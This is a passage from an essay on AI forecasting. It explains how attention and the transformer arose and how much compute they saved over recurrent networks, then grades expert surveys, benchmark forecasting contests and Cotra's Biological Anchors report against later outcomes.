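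The lower figure extends the old compute trend from Bengio's network, and the upper one assumes a year-long run on the fastest supercomputer that Legg expected by 2020. Someone who spread the probability evenly between them on a logarithmic scale would have given about a 30% chance to a run at least as large as GPT-3's. This calculation is generous, because few people in 2008 would have taken seriously the possibility of using the world's best computer for a year to predict text. Still, it would have been much more useful than extending the old trend as a single line or refusing to give a number.

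| Method of forecasting | Date | Capability | Method | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the compute trend | Fail: a run of GPT-3's size in 2049 or 2064 | No mark | No mark | Fail: short by a factor of 70,000 or more |
| Limit set by the fastest supercomputer | Pass, but only as a limit: not before about 2012 | No mark | No mark | Pass, but only as a limit |
| Extending learning curves for text | No mark | Partial pass: better translation and word choice | Fail: existing methods with more text | Pass on text, no mark on compute |

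A more accurate compute forecast would not have helped much in predicting capability. Someone who knew GPT-3's exact training compute, but had only the learning curves of 2008, would have known how large a model to expect but had no reason to think it could hold a conversation. The formula that converts compute into perplexity also came from transformers, so using it in 2008 would have meant assuming that any design invented by 2020 would improve with scale at least as quickly as transformers do.

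## Whether large language models needed the transformer

Researchers have since tested that assumption by training transformers and other designs on the same text and comparing the results. A forecaster in 2008 did not have to foresee the transformer if another design would have worked about as well. But if only the transformer would have worked, even a perfect forecast of training compute would have led to the wrong conclusion.

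### Recurrent networks

Before 2017, most neural networks for text were recurrent. A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates after every word:

new state = f(old state, current word)

The function f is a layer of the network that uses the same weights at every step. Another layer turns the current state into probabilities for the next word. Unlike an n-gram model, a recurrent network can in principle use information from the beginning of a long text.

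In practice the memory fades. The state has a fixed number of entries, so new words gradually overwrite what earlier words left there, and the error signals that train the network also shrink as they pass back through the text. Researchers in 2008 already had a partial remedy in the LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. The LSTM greatly reduces the problem by using a separate memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. If a gate multiplies a stored number by 0.99 at each step, 37% of it remains after 100 steps.

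The LSTM still had to process each text sequentially during training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a program can prepare the lists of numbers for all the words at once, but has to calculate the hidden states one after another because each depends on the one before. A text of 1,000 words therefore takes 1,000 consecutive steps, however many processors are available.

### Attention as an aid to translation

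By 2014 several groups had built translators from two recurrent networks. One network read the English sentence and compressed it into a single list of numbers, and the other wrote the French sentence from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that one list of fixed length was too small for a long sentence. They kept a separate list for every English word and gave the writing network access to all of them. For each French word, their program does the following:

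1. A small network scores how relevant each English word is to the next French word.
2. The program converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each English word's list by its weight and adds up the results.
4. The writing network uses this weighted average, together with its own hidden state, to choose the French word.

This mechanism is called attention. When the network translated "the man" as "l'homme", it put weight on both English words to produce "l'", because the French article depends on the noun. The network learned to assign these weights as it learned to translate, without anyone marking which English words correspond to which French ones.

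Bahdanau and colleagues trained translation networks with and without attention on the same text. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. Without attention, quality fell sharply as sentences got longer. In one long sentence, the network without attention translated "based on his status as a health care worker" into the French for "depending on his state of health". The attention network trained on the longer sentences showed no decline even at 50 words or more.

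The established phrase-based program still scored highest overall, at 33.3. But the networks' vocabularies were limited to the 30,000 most frequent words of each language. On sentences without unknown words, a network with attention, trained for longer, scored 36.2, and the phrase-based program scored 35.6.

A forecaster in 2008 would have had trouble predicting attention, because it solved a problem in neural translators, which hardly anyone was building yet. Adding attention to these translators left them recurrent, so training them still took one step per word.

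### How the transformer works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent network and kept the attention. In a transformer, the words of a text exchange information with one another directly, through this formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, the query, key and value, by multiplying the word's own list of numbers by three learned matrices. Q, K and V are these lists stacked into matrices. QKᵀ multiplies every query by every key, which gives a score for each pair of words. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from becoming too large for the network to train well. The softmax turns each word's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the result for that word is the weighted average of the values.

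Take the phrase "the river bank" and calculate the result for "bank", which could mean the side of a river or a financial company. Suppose its query is (2, 1, 0, 0). The keys have four entries, so √d is 2. The values have two entries, the first for water and the second for money. (These numbers are invented, and the entries in a real network rarely have such clear meanings.)

| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
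|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

To multiply the query by a key, multiply the matching entries and add them up. For "river" this gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Each weight is the number in the fifth column divided by the column's total, 11.11. The weighted average of the values is then:

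0.09 × (0, 0) + 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.91, 0.24)

The value for "bank" had equal amounts of water and money. Because of the neighbouring word, the result has almost four times as much water as money, which makes it clear that "bank" has its water-related meaning here.

The 2017 model did this eight times in parallel in each layer, each time with different tables of weights and with keys of 64 entries. It had six layers for reading and six for writing, and between attention steps an ordinary neural network processed each word separately. A weighted average ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues also added numbers encoding each word's position to that word's list.

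### Why it suits parallel chips

The calculation for "bank" uses the queries, keys and values of the three words, but not the finished results for "the" or "river". A chip can therefore calculate all three results at once, by multiplying a matrix of queries by a matrix of keys to get nine scores. Graphics processors are very good at multiplying matrices. During training the whole text is already available, so a transformer can also predict every next word at the same time, as long as the program blocks the scores for later words. The trained model still writes one token at a time.

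Engineers can also keep parallel chips busy with a recurrent network by training it on many texts at once. But Vaswani and colleagues point out that few long texts fit in a chip's memory together.

The drawback of attention is that the number of scores it computes grows with the square of the text's length. With n words and d numbers per word, an attention layer takes roughly n² × d operations and a recurrent layer n × d². If d is 512, a sentence of 50 words takes 1.3 million operations with attention and 13 million with recurrence, while a text of 5,000 words takes 13 billion with attention and 1.3 billion with recurrence. But the recurrent layer has to process those 5,000 words in 5,000 sequential steps, whereas the number of sequential steps for attention does not depend on the text's length. Attention also connects any two words in one step, so information from a distant word does not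 have to be preserved through many updates of a hidden state.

In English–German translation, a small transformer scored 27.3 BLEU after 3.3 × 10^18 training operations, or 12 hours on eight graphics processors. Google's recurrent translator, which already had attention, had scored 24.6 with seven times as many operations. In English–French translation, the small transformer scored 38.1, below the recurrent translator's 39.9, but a larger transformer scored 41.8 with about a sixth of the recurrent translator's operations.

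A third candidate, the convolutional network, also processes all positions in parallel, but each unit combines only a few neighbouring words, so information from distant words has to pass through several layers. One such network had scored 25.2 in English–German translation, below the small transformer, despite using three times as much compute. Without the transformer, developers who wanted to use parallel chips could have scaled up this design.

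### Measuring the transformer's contribution

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared the two main designs by training LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, with the same context of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of the context as well as transformers with the same number of weights, but they did worse on later tokens. So even with its improved memory, the LSTM did not make full use of a long text.

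However, models with the same number of weights may need different amounts of compute. In the same experiments, a transformer that reuses its weights several times for each token did slightly better than an ordinary transformer of equal size, but only by doing more computation per weight. A forecaster needs to know how much training compute a design saves at a given level of performance, which researchers call its compute-equivalent gain. If a new design reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, its gain is 10.

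Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated such gains from published results. They collected the perplexities of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which a model's weights and training text become more effective each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gave a total gain of about 22,000-fold.

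To isolate the transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues added a term that lowers the predicted loss of transformers by a constant proportion. The data included 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent. The best estimate of the transformer's gain was a factor of 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The estimate may be too low because they did not control for context length, and transformers do best on long contexts.

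A constant gain is also a strong assumption. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested it by training LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, from 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 30 million, and fitting a curve to the best loss at each level of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of about 200), and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4 (a perplexity of about 81). Extending the curves gave a gain of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels (1.3 × 10^22 operations), it gave a gain of 352 times even for an early type of transformer.

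They also removed the main changes that developers had made to transformers since 2017, such as new ways of encoding position. This made the transformer less efficient by about the same factor at every scale, so the gain that grew with scale came from the change of design itself. Each later refinement brought a small gain, and together they brought less than the product of their separate gains.

These large figures need caution. The biggest networks in the experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, and 1.3 × 10^22 operations is about a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin. A small error in a curve's slope becomes a large error in the gain at that distance. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that they found little research on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. (They compare their figure of 77 with a gain of 60 that they attribute to Ho and colleagues.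 That figure seems to come from an older translation experiment that Ho and colleagues quote, since their own estimate was 7.2.)

Still, a gain that grows with scale would explain why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree so much. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their weights for each token and need about half the compute of ordinary transformers. If developers train them with more compute each year, their measured gain over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even though nobody has invented anything new and their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who extends a curve of algorithmic progress may therefore be partly counting growth in compute twice.

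Better text explains another part of the measured progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) combined model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to 10^19 operations. At that scale, improvements in data were worth a factor of 12.0 and improvements in models a factor of 3.7. All the designs were transformers, so the experiment does not measure the gain from inventing the transformer, and filtering text may help large models less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data and a few scale-dependent changes may explain most of what researchers had counted as algorithmic progress.

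The September experiment comes with a warning about compute-equivalent gains in general. A better design may help mainly by letting developers use far more compute without training becoming unstable or impossibly slow. Compute-equivalent gains don't measure this benefit, which was probably a large part of the transformer's value.

### A benchmark without a jump

There is also an argument that the transformer made little difference to text prediction. It relies on results from the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words of news text that researchers have long used to compare language models. The best perplexities on it improved fairly steadily from about 2014, and the pace stayed about the same in 2017 and 2018, when the first transformer language models appeared.

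But the Penn Treebank is a poor test of the transformer's advantage. Training a network with 20 million weights takes about 1.2 × 10^14 operations for one pass through a million words, and about 10^16 for a hundred passes. At that scale, the transformer's gain is only about eightfold, based on the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. With so little text, overfitting also limits performance more than compute does, so a design that saves compute helps little. Researchers were still learning how to prevent overfitting in LSTMs in 2017, which helped the older design keep up.

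Ho and colleagues' data include larger collections, and their result is less clear. When they let the rate of progress change at the start of 2017, they estimated much faster progress afterwards, but the difference was usually slight when they put the change in other years from 2016 to 2020. They did not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration, but warned that their method could easily miss a modest one.

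The benchmark argument is right that someone extending the perplexity trend did not need to know the next design, if perplexity kept improving at the same pace when the design changed. But a smooth curve does not show that progress would have continued without the transformer, because researchers may have found the transformer just as improvements to LSTMs were running out.

### New recurrent designs

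Newer recurrent networks are better evidence on whether the transformer was necessary, because some of them now compete with it at equal compute. They train in parallel thanks to a simple change. In an LSTM, each new state passes through a curved function before the next step, so the steps have to happen in order. Many recent designs update their memory S using only multiplication and addition. In the version that Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, give for a design called Lightning Attention, the memory after word t is:

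S_t = γ S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

Here k and v are a word's key and value, as in a transformer, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes old information fade. After three words, the memory is:

S_3 = v_3 k_3ᵀ + γ v_2 k_2ᵀ + γ² v_1 k_1ᵀ

None of the three terms depends on the others, so a chip can calculate them all at once. Later variants improve the memory. Mamba-2 lets γ change with each token, so the network can keep some information for longer, and Gated DeltaNet removes what it had stored under a key before writing something new there. In all of them, the memory stays the same size however long the text is, and compute grows in proportion to the text's length instead of its square.

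*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these comparisons. It covers 380 xLSTM models, a modern successor to the LSTM, and 292 transformers similar to Meta's Llama 2. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion weights, and the largest training runs took 8.5 × 10^22 operations, more than a quarter of GPT-3's training compute. At every level of compute tested, the xLSTM models had a lower loss than the transformers. Beck and colleagues suggest that this is because updating a recurrent memory takes less compute than attention, which leaves more for a larger network.

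The result is impressive, but three of the five researchers, including Hochreiter, work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM. The researchers based the training settings for both designs on those of an earlier xLSTM model, which may have favoured xLSTM. A design can also have a low average loss and still do badly on the few tokens that require exact recall of something much earlier in the text.

Other recent work has found similar results for average accuracy. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) describes a variant of Mamba-2 that is as accurate as standard attention and needs only constant memory. Hybrids are more common, and use attention in some layers and a method that needs less computation in the others. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that a hybrid trained more efficiently than Olmo 3, an openly available transformer, and did better on later tests, including some with long texts.

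Hybrids still seem to rely on attention to retrieve distant information. Qiao and colleagues compared six hybrids with a full transformer, in models of 15 to 477 million weights. Half of each hybrid's layers used ordinary attention, and the other half used either a recurrent memory or attention restricted to nearby tokens. Average losses were almost the same for all seven designs. The researchers then limited one type of layer at a time to about the last 2,000 tokens. Limiting the ordinary attention layers made predictions on long documents much worse, while limiting the other layers changed almost nothing, even when those layers had a recurrent memory that could in principle carry information from the beginning of the document.

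This does not show that recurrent layers are incapable of long-range recall, since a network that already recalls through attention gains little from learning to do so in its recurrent layers too. The models were also small. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrids, recurrent layers help to form the query and ordinary attention performs the lookup. On this evidence, attention is hard to replace for exact recall, but a large language model does not need it in every layer. Removing recurrence completely, as the transformer did in 2017, was probably unnecessary.

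### How much later without it

These recurrent designs appeared several years after the transformer. They use its keys, queries and values, and draw on much of what researchers had learned by scaling transformers up. They show that other designs can work, but they don't show that someone would have found one by 2020. A rough estimate of the possible delay assumes that developers would have kept using older designs and made up the difference with more compute. Training compute has grown by a factor of about 4.4 a year since 2010, so the delay in years is the logarithm of the transformer's gain in compute efficiency divided by the logarithm of 4.4.

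| Estimate of the transformer's gain | Gain | Wait for enough extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, low end | 3.3 | 0.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, best estimate | 7.2 | 1.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 compute | 77 | 2.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 compute | 352 | 4.0 years |

With a delay of four years, a model as good as GPT-3 would have arrived in 2024 instead of 2020. The delay could have been longer. Companies spent more on training because larger models kept improving, and might have spent less on a design that improved more slowly. A recurrent network also might not have been able to use 352 times as much compute in a reasonable time, because its steps have to run in sequence. But the delay could also have been shorter, because thousands of researchers would have been working on recurrent and convolutional networks instead of transformers, and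 the change that lets a recurrent network train in parallel uses only school algebra.

A delay of a few years is small compared with the uncertainty a forecaster faced in 2008, when the compute data alone were consistent with any date from 2012 to 2064. Failing to foresee the transformer would therefore have mattered little for a forecast of the date made then, but more for a forecast made in 2016 for 2020.

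### Changes that were hard to foresee

The history of the transformer suggests four reasons why some design changes are hard to predict, even for people who follow a field closely.

A forecaster in 2008 did not have most of the main parts that the transformer later combined. Attention dates from 2014, and the connections that carry information around a layer date from 2015. Only the layers that process each word separately and the idea of giving each word a list of learned numbers were familiar in 2008. Even someone who had all the parts in 2016 would have had little reason to discard the recurrent network, because almost everyone treated it as the core of the system and attention as an accessory.

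Some designs succeed because they suit particular hardware. Bahdanau and colleagues had used a small network to score how relevant one word is to another. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied queries by keys instead. They noted that the two methods need similar amounts of computation in theory, but multiplication is much faster in practice because engineers have optimised it heavily. To foresee such a choice, a forecaster in 2008 would have had to know which operations would run fast on the chips of 2017. In 2008, the tools for general programming on graphics processors were only a year old.

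The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute and becomes clear only at large scale. Bengio's 2003 network used about 5 × 10^15 operations. At that scale, the curves of Gundlach and colleagues imply less than an eightfold gain in compute efficiency, and under the 2020 scaling law, eight times the compute lowers the loss by only about 10%. A laboratory that had tested a transformer in 2008 could easily have seen it as one of many modest improvements. Ho and colleagues note that older designs can even be more efficient than transformers at small scales. Small experiments can therefore lead researchers to reject a design that would do best at large scale, and they are unlikely to fund a large experiment without a reason to expect better results.

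Finally, people may know a training objective without realising how many tasks it serves. Next-word prediction was already old in 2008, and researchers developed both attention and the transformer while trying to improve translation. Bahdanau and colleagues mentioned that they could have pretrained part of their network on a much larger collection of text in one language, but they used only translated sentence pairs. To show that their design was general, Vaswani and colleagues trained it separately to analyse grammar. Because researchers measured each system on the task they had built it for, they did not discover how many other tasks a model trained only to continue text could do. They could not have discovered this in 2008 anyway, because no model was large enough.

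## How forecasts of AI made between 2016 and 2022 turned out

By 2016 deep learning had dominated AI research for about four years, and from 2020 forecasters could study GPT-3. If the forecasts of 2008 failed only because the events were far away, forecasts from these later years should have been much better. Several groups predicted dates, test scores or amounts of computation that we can now check.

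### Thirty-two milestones

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied. Respondents estimated when AI would reach milestones from a list of 32, ranging from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each respondent saw only some of the list, so between 24 and 52 people answered each question.

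In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the writer Scott Alexander compared the answers with what had happened and called the overall result "just right". He counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later. Only one result fell outside the respondents' 90% range. AI had not yet beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, though respondents had been almost sure it would by then. The median forecast for when AI could write a good high-school history essay was 2023, the year he judged that it could.

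| Milestone | 2016 survey, published date | 2016 survey, Alexander's date | 2022 survey | Reached, in Alexander's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer short factual questions | 2023 | 2021 | 2026.5 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
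| Write a high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Fold laundry | 2022 | 2021.5 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Prove publishable new theorems | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 | Not by June 2023 |

The essay forecast is less impressive in the published version, which gives 2026. Grace and colleagues asked each question in two ways. Some respondents named the year by which a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, and others gave its probability after 10, 25 and 50 years. The published dates average the two, while Alexander apparently used only the named years. Only 42 people answered the essay question.

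The balance between early and late milestones also depends on when Alexander graded them. All six early ones were forecast for 2026. In June 2023, a milestone with that date could count as early or undecided, but not yet as late. Of the nine that respondents expected by 2022, AI reached one on time and three up to a year late, and had not reached the other five. (That makes eight late milestones in his table, although he counted six.) Paleka and colleagues describe this problem with grading only resolved forecasts.

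On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper point out that games and robotics progressed more slowly than the 2016 respondents expected, while language and programming progressed more quickly. These errors partly cancelled out. Five of Alexander's six early milestones involved language or code, and anyone who used the responses to forecast language models in particular would have got dates several years too late.

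The respondents also had no settled view of when machines would outperform people at all work. They put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2061. A separate group, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave about 2138, though the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected such machines in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected them in 74.

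The 2016 survey was still an improvement on those from around 2008, which had hardly any questions about text. The organisers asked about writing essays, translating and answering open-ended questions, and researchers expected AI to manage most of these within about ten years.

### The same questions in 2022

Katja Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and the same definition of an expert. About 740 people answered, including 45 who had taken part in 2016. Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than the new medians and none that came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

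AI had already reached some of the milestones before the 2022 survey. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading poker players, including a World Series champion, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. A few people answered "zero years", so it was possible to say that AI had already reached the milestone, but others may have assumed that a survey about the future would not ask about something AI could already do.

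That excuse doesn't apply to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. The judges who helped with the grading decided that it met five more milestones, which the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. However, the judges were generous. In full, the two milestones on factual questions require the system to find its answers on the internet and to do better than an expert who also has internet access. The first version of ChatGPT could not search the web, and it often invented facts. A stricter judge might have dated these two milestones a year or two later, which would still have been earlier than the respondents forecast.

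Respondents predicted the order in which AI would reach milestones hardly better than they predicted the dates. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected AI to reach a milestone and how soon it did. Respondents again expected Angry Birds to be the first milestone AI reached.

To explain why a similar group of people looked so much worse six years later, Alexander suggests that respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable for each kind of task: about three years for easy ones, five to ten for medium ones and fifty for hard ones. If someone says "six years" in both 2016 and 2022 and the event happens in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five. The forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later between the surveys. It should have moved by six years if respondents had a fixed wait in mind, and not at all if they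 had fixed dates in mind. Armstrong and Sotala had found a similar habit in much older predictions of human-level AI.

In a survey taken between the two, some forecast dates again moved earlier and others later. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, analysed the answers of 296 researchers, most of whom replied in the autumn of 2019, after the release of GPT-2. They expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034. The equivalent date from the 2016 answers was 2059 by Zhang and colleagues' method and 2049 in the original paper, so the choice of averaging method alone changed the date by ten years. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed 49 of the original respondents, whose date for machines doing every task better than people had moved from 2062 to 2076. That shift is longer than the time between the surveys, but with so few people it could be chance.

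At least one revision went in the right direction. In Alexander's table, the forecast date for publishable mathematics moved 29 years closer between 2016 and 2022. The new date was probably still too late, since Cotra was already debating whether AI could get a paper into a top mathematics journal in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

### A contest with exact scores

People can disagree about whether a milestone has been reached. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, avoided this problem by asking forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. MATH contains problems from American high-school competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on subjects from school to professional level. Of the other two, one tested whether programs could recognize actions in videos, and the other whether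 they could recognize images altered to fool them.

Steinhardt recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. In August 2021 they gave probability distributions for the best score that any system would have reached by 30 June of each of the next four years. The first results came in after ten months:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
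| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters were roughly right about vision and badly wrong about text. They had considered even 20% accuracy on MATH extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected less progress than the forecasters did, and he thought most of his colleagues expected even less. The creators of MATH had written that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

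The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, a large language model with extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Google published it on the last day that counted. The best score until then had been about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. A single deadline is therefore a poor measure of the forecasters' skill. Their real mistake was to give almost no probability to a jump in scores on a benchmark that was only months old and that few groups had seriously tried to solve.

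The low prizes and Hypermind's awkward interface may have hurt the forecasts, but they can't explain the whole error. Steinhardt separately paid a respected group of forecasters to predict the MATH score in 2026, and Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

Forecasts improved in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, which he later graded in *AI forecasting* (Steinhardt, 2023). Both results were near the middle of what he expected. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, was at his 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly again, even though their forecasts closed a month later.

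Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so he could check whether he was right by luck. For MATH he had listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models, more training on mathematics and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated what each might add. Most of the gain came from sources on his list. But he had forgotten that larger models are usually also trained on more general text. He had also forgotten that the next model to set the record might use less mathematical text than Minerva, and it did. For MMLU he correctly expected the gain to come mainly from scaling up. Two questions over one year are not much evidence, but no other forecast from the period was checked in such detail.

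In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting politics and other general subjects. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that a model would score above 55% on MATH in 2024, and a model passed that score in 2023. Steinhardt concluded that the AI experts had done better, but his ranking was provisional because he used Metaculus's later forecasts for 2024 instead of the actual results.

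Metaculus has data on a wider range of questions. Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no forecasts, 56 of them about AI, that compared the crowd with a formula that predicts events only from how often they have happened before. The crowd beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. But the crowd's predicted dates for general AI were unstable. One fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose again, and dropped sharply in April 2022, when Google published results for its language model PaLM that mostly confirmed known scaling laws.

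### How Biological Anchors worked

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to replace such guesses with a calculation. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The report treats compute as the main bottleneck, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, and the calculation has four steps:

1. **Compute required.** Estimate how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Call this R.
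2. **Compute affordable.** Forecast the price of computation and the largest sum anyone will spend on a training run. Together they give the number of operations available in year t, C(t).
3. **Algorithmic progress.** Estimate how many times further each operation will go in year t than in 2020. Call this A(t).
4. **Date.** Find the first year in which C(t) × A(t) is at least R.

Effective compute is the product C(t) × A(t). If physical compute is 100 times what it was in 2020 and algorithms are 10 times as efficient, effective compute has grown 1,000-fold.

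Nobody knew R, so Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain does while growing up, and the highest was all the computation done by the brains of our evolutionary ancestors. Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors based on how much training a network roughly as powerful as a brain would need. The amount of training depends on how long the network has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. If each training example takes a year of the network's time instead of a second, training needs about 30 million times as much compute.

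Cotra gave each anchor a weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. This gave a probability for each year instead of a single date. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, her best guess was a 46% chance that enough compute would be affordable by 2050, and her overall median was 2050.

### How its numbers held up

In 2026 Alexander reviewed the report on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He thinks it was right about the hardest question, whether AI would keep improving mainly because developers trained it with more compute. It also came close on the growth of spending and the price of computation. But Cotra's figures imply that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and the measured growth was a factor of 10.7.

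Most of the difference is in step 3. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and Epoch AI estimates 3.0 times. Physical compute grew 3.6 times a year (the same number as her total, by coincidence), and her figures imply about 2.8. To see how much each error matters, suppose that effective compute has to grow by twelve powers of ten, roughly the distance Alexander describes:

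| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6 | 22 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.7 | 18 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting the algorithms saves nine years and correcting the hardware saves four. (Cotra's own median is later than 22 years because she expected growth in spending to slow down.)

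Cotra based her figure for algorithms mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 a year. She then lowered the rate because researchers had worked directly on that benchmark, which they could not do for a transformative model that did not exist. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the error in the algorithmic rate, and the use of AlexNet accounts for the rest. Alexander cites later research in which measured progress is up to ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was easy by 2019.

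Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on this component than on the model's other three main ones. A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist pointed out at the time that she had spent her effort on the wrong parts. Marius Hobbhahn, who later guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster, objected that the model used single values for such rates instead of ranges. A range would have shown how much the date depended on this number. It would probably also have raised the probability of dates as early as those many people now expect, which the model put at 10% or less.

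Researchers still dispute the true rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues argue that some of the measured gain appears only because models have become larger. If they are right, part of what Cotra seemed to miss about algorithms was an effect of scale. Her forecast of effective compute was too low either way.

Alexander took the comparison from a report card by John Crox, who updated a later model by Tom Davidson that builds on Cotra's. According to Alexander, putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model changes its date for AGI to 2030. But Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, made two changes. With the faster growth in compute and algorithms, the date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 only to late 2034. Crox then estimated that the AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and inferred that full automation would need about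 5,000 times less effective compute than Davidson had assumed. Only both changes together gave a date around 2030. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data. (His growth rates also differ from Alexander's: about 12 times a year against an original 2.5.)

This weakens Alexander's conclusion that one or two wrong parameters spoiled an otherwise excellent forecast. The estimate of the compute required may also have been wrong, and nobody can check it until someone builds such an AI. Alexander considers 2030 a good answer because it matches current opinion, so he is judging an old forecast by newer ones. Yudkowsky objected that new ideas would make such calculations obsolete. Alexander thinks this has not happened so far, but that question is open too. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022, partly because GPT models impressed her more than she expected.

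Cotra forecast spending far better than the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. In a 2023 reply on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. In a comment on his update, Crox cites an estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. That is less than half of Cotra's figure but already at least twice what the tournament's forecasters expected for 2030.

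### Brooks and the "next big thing"

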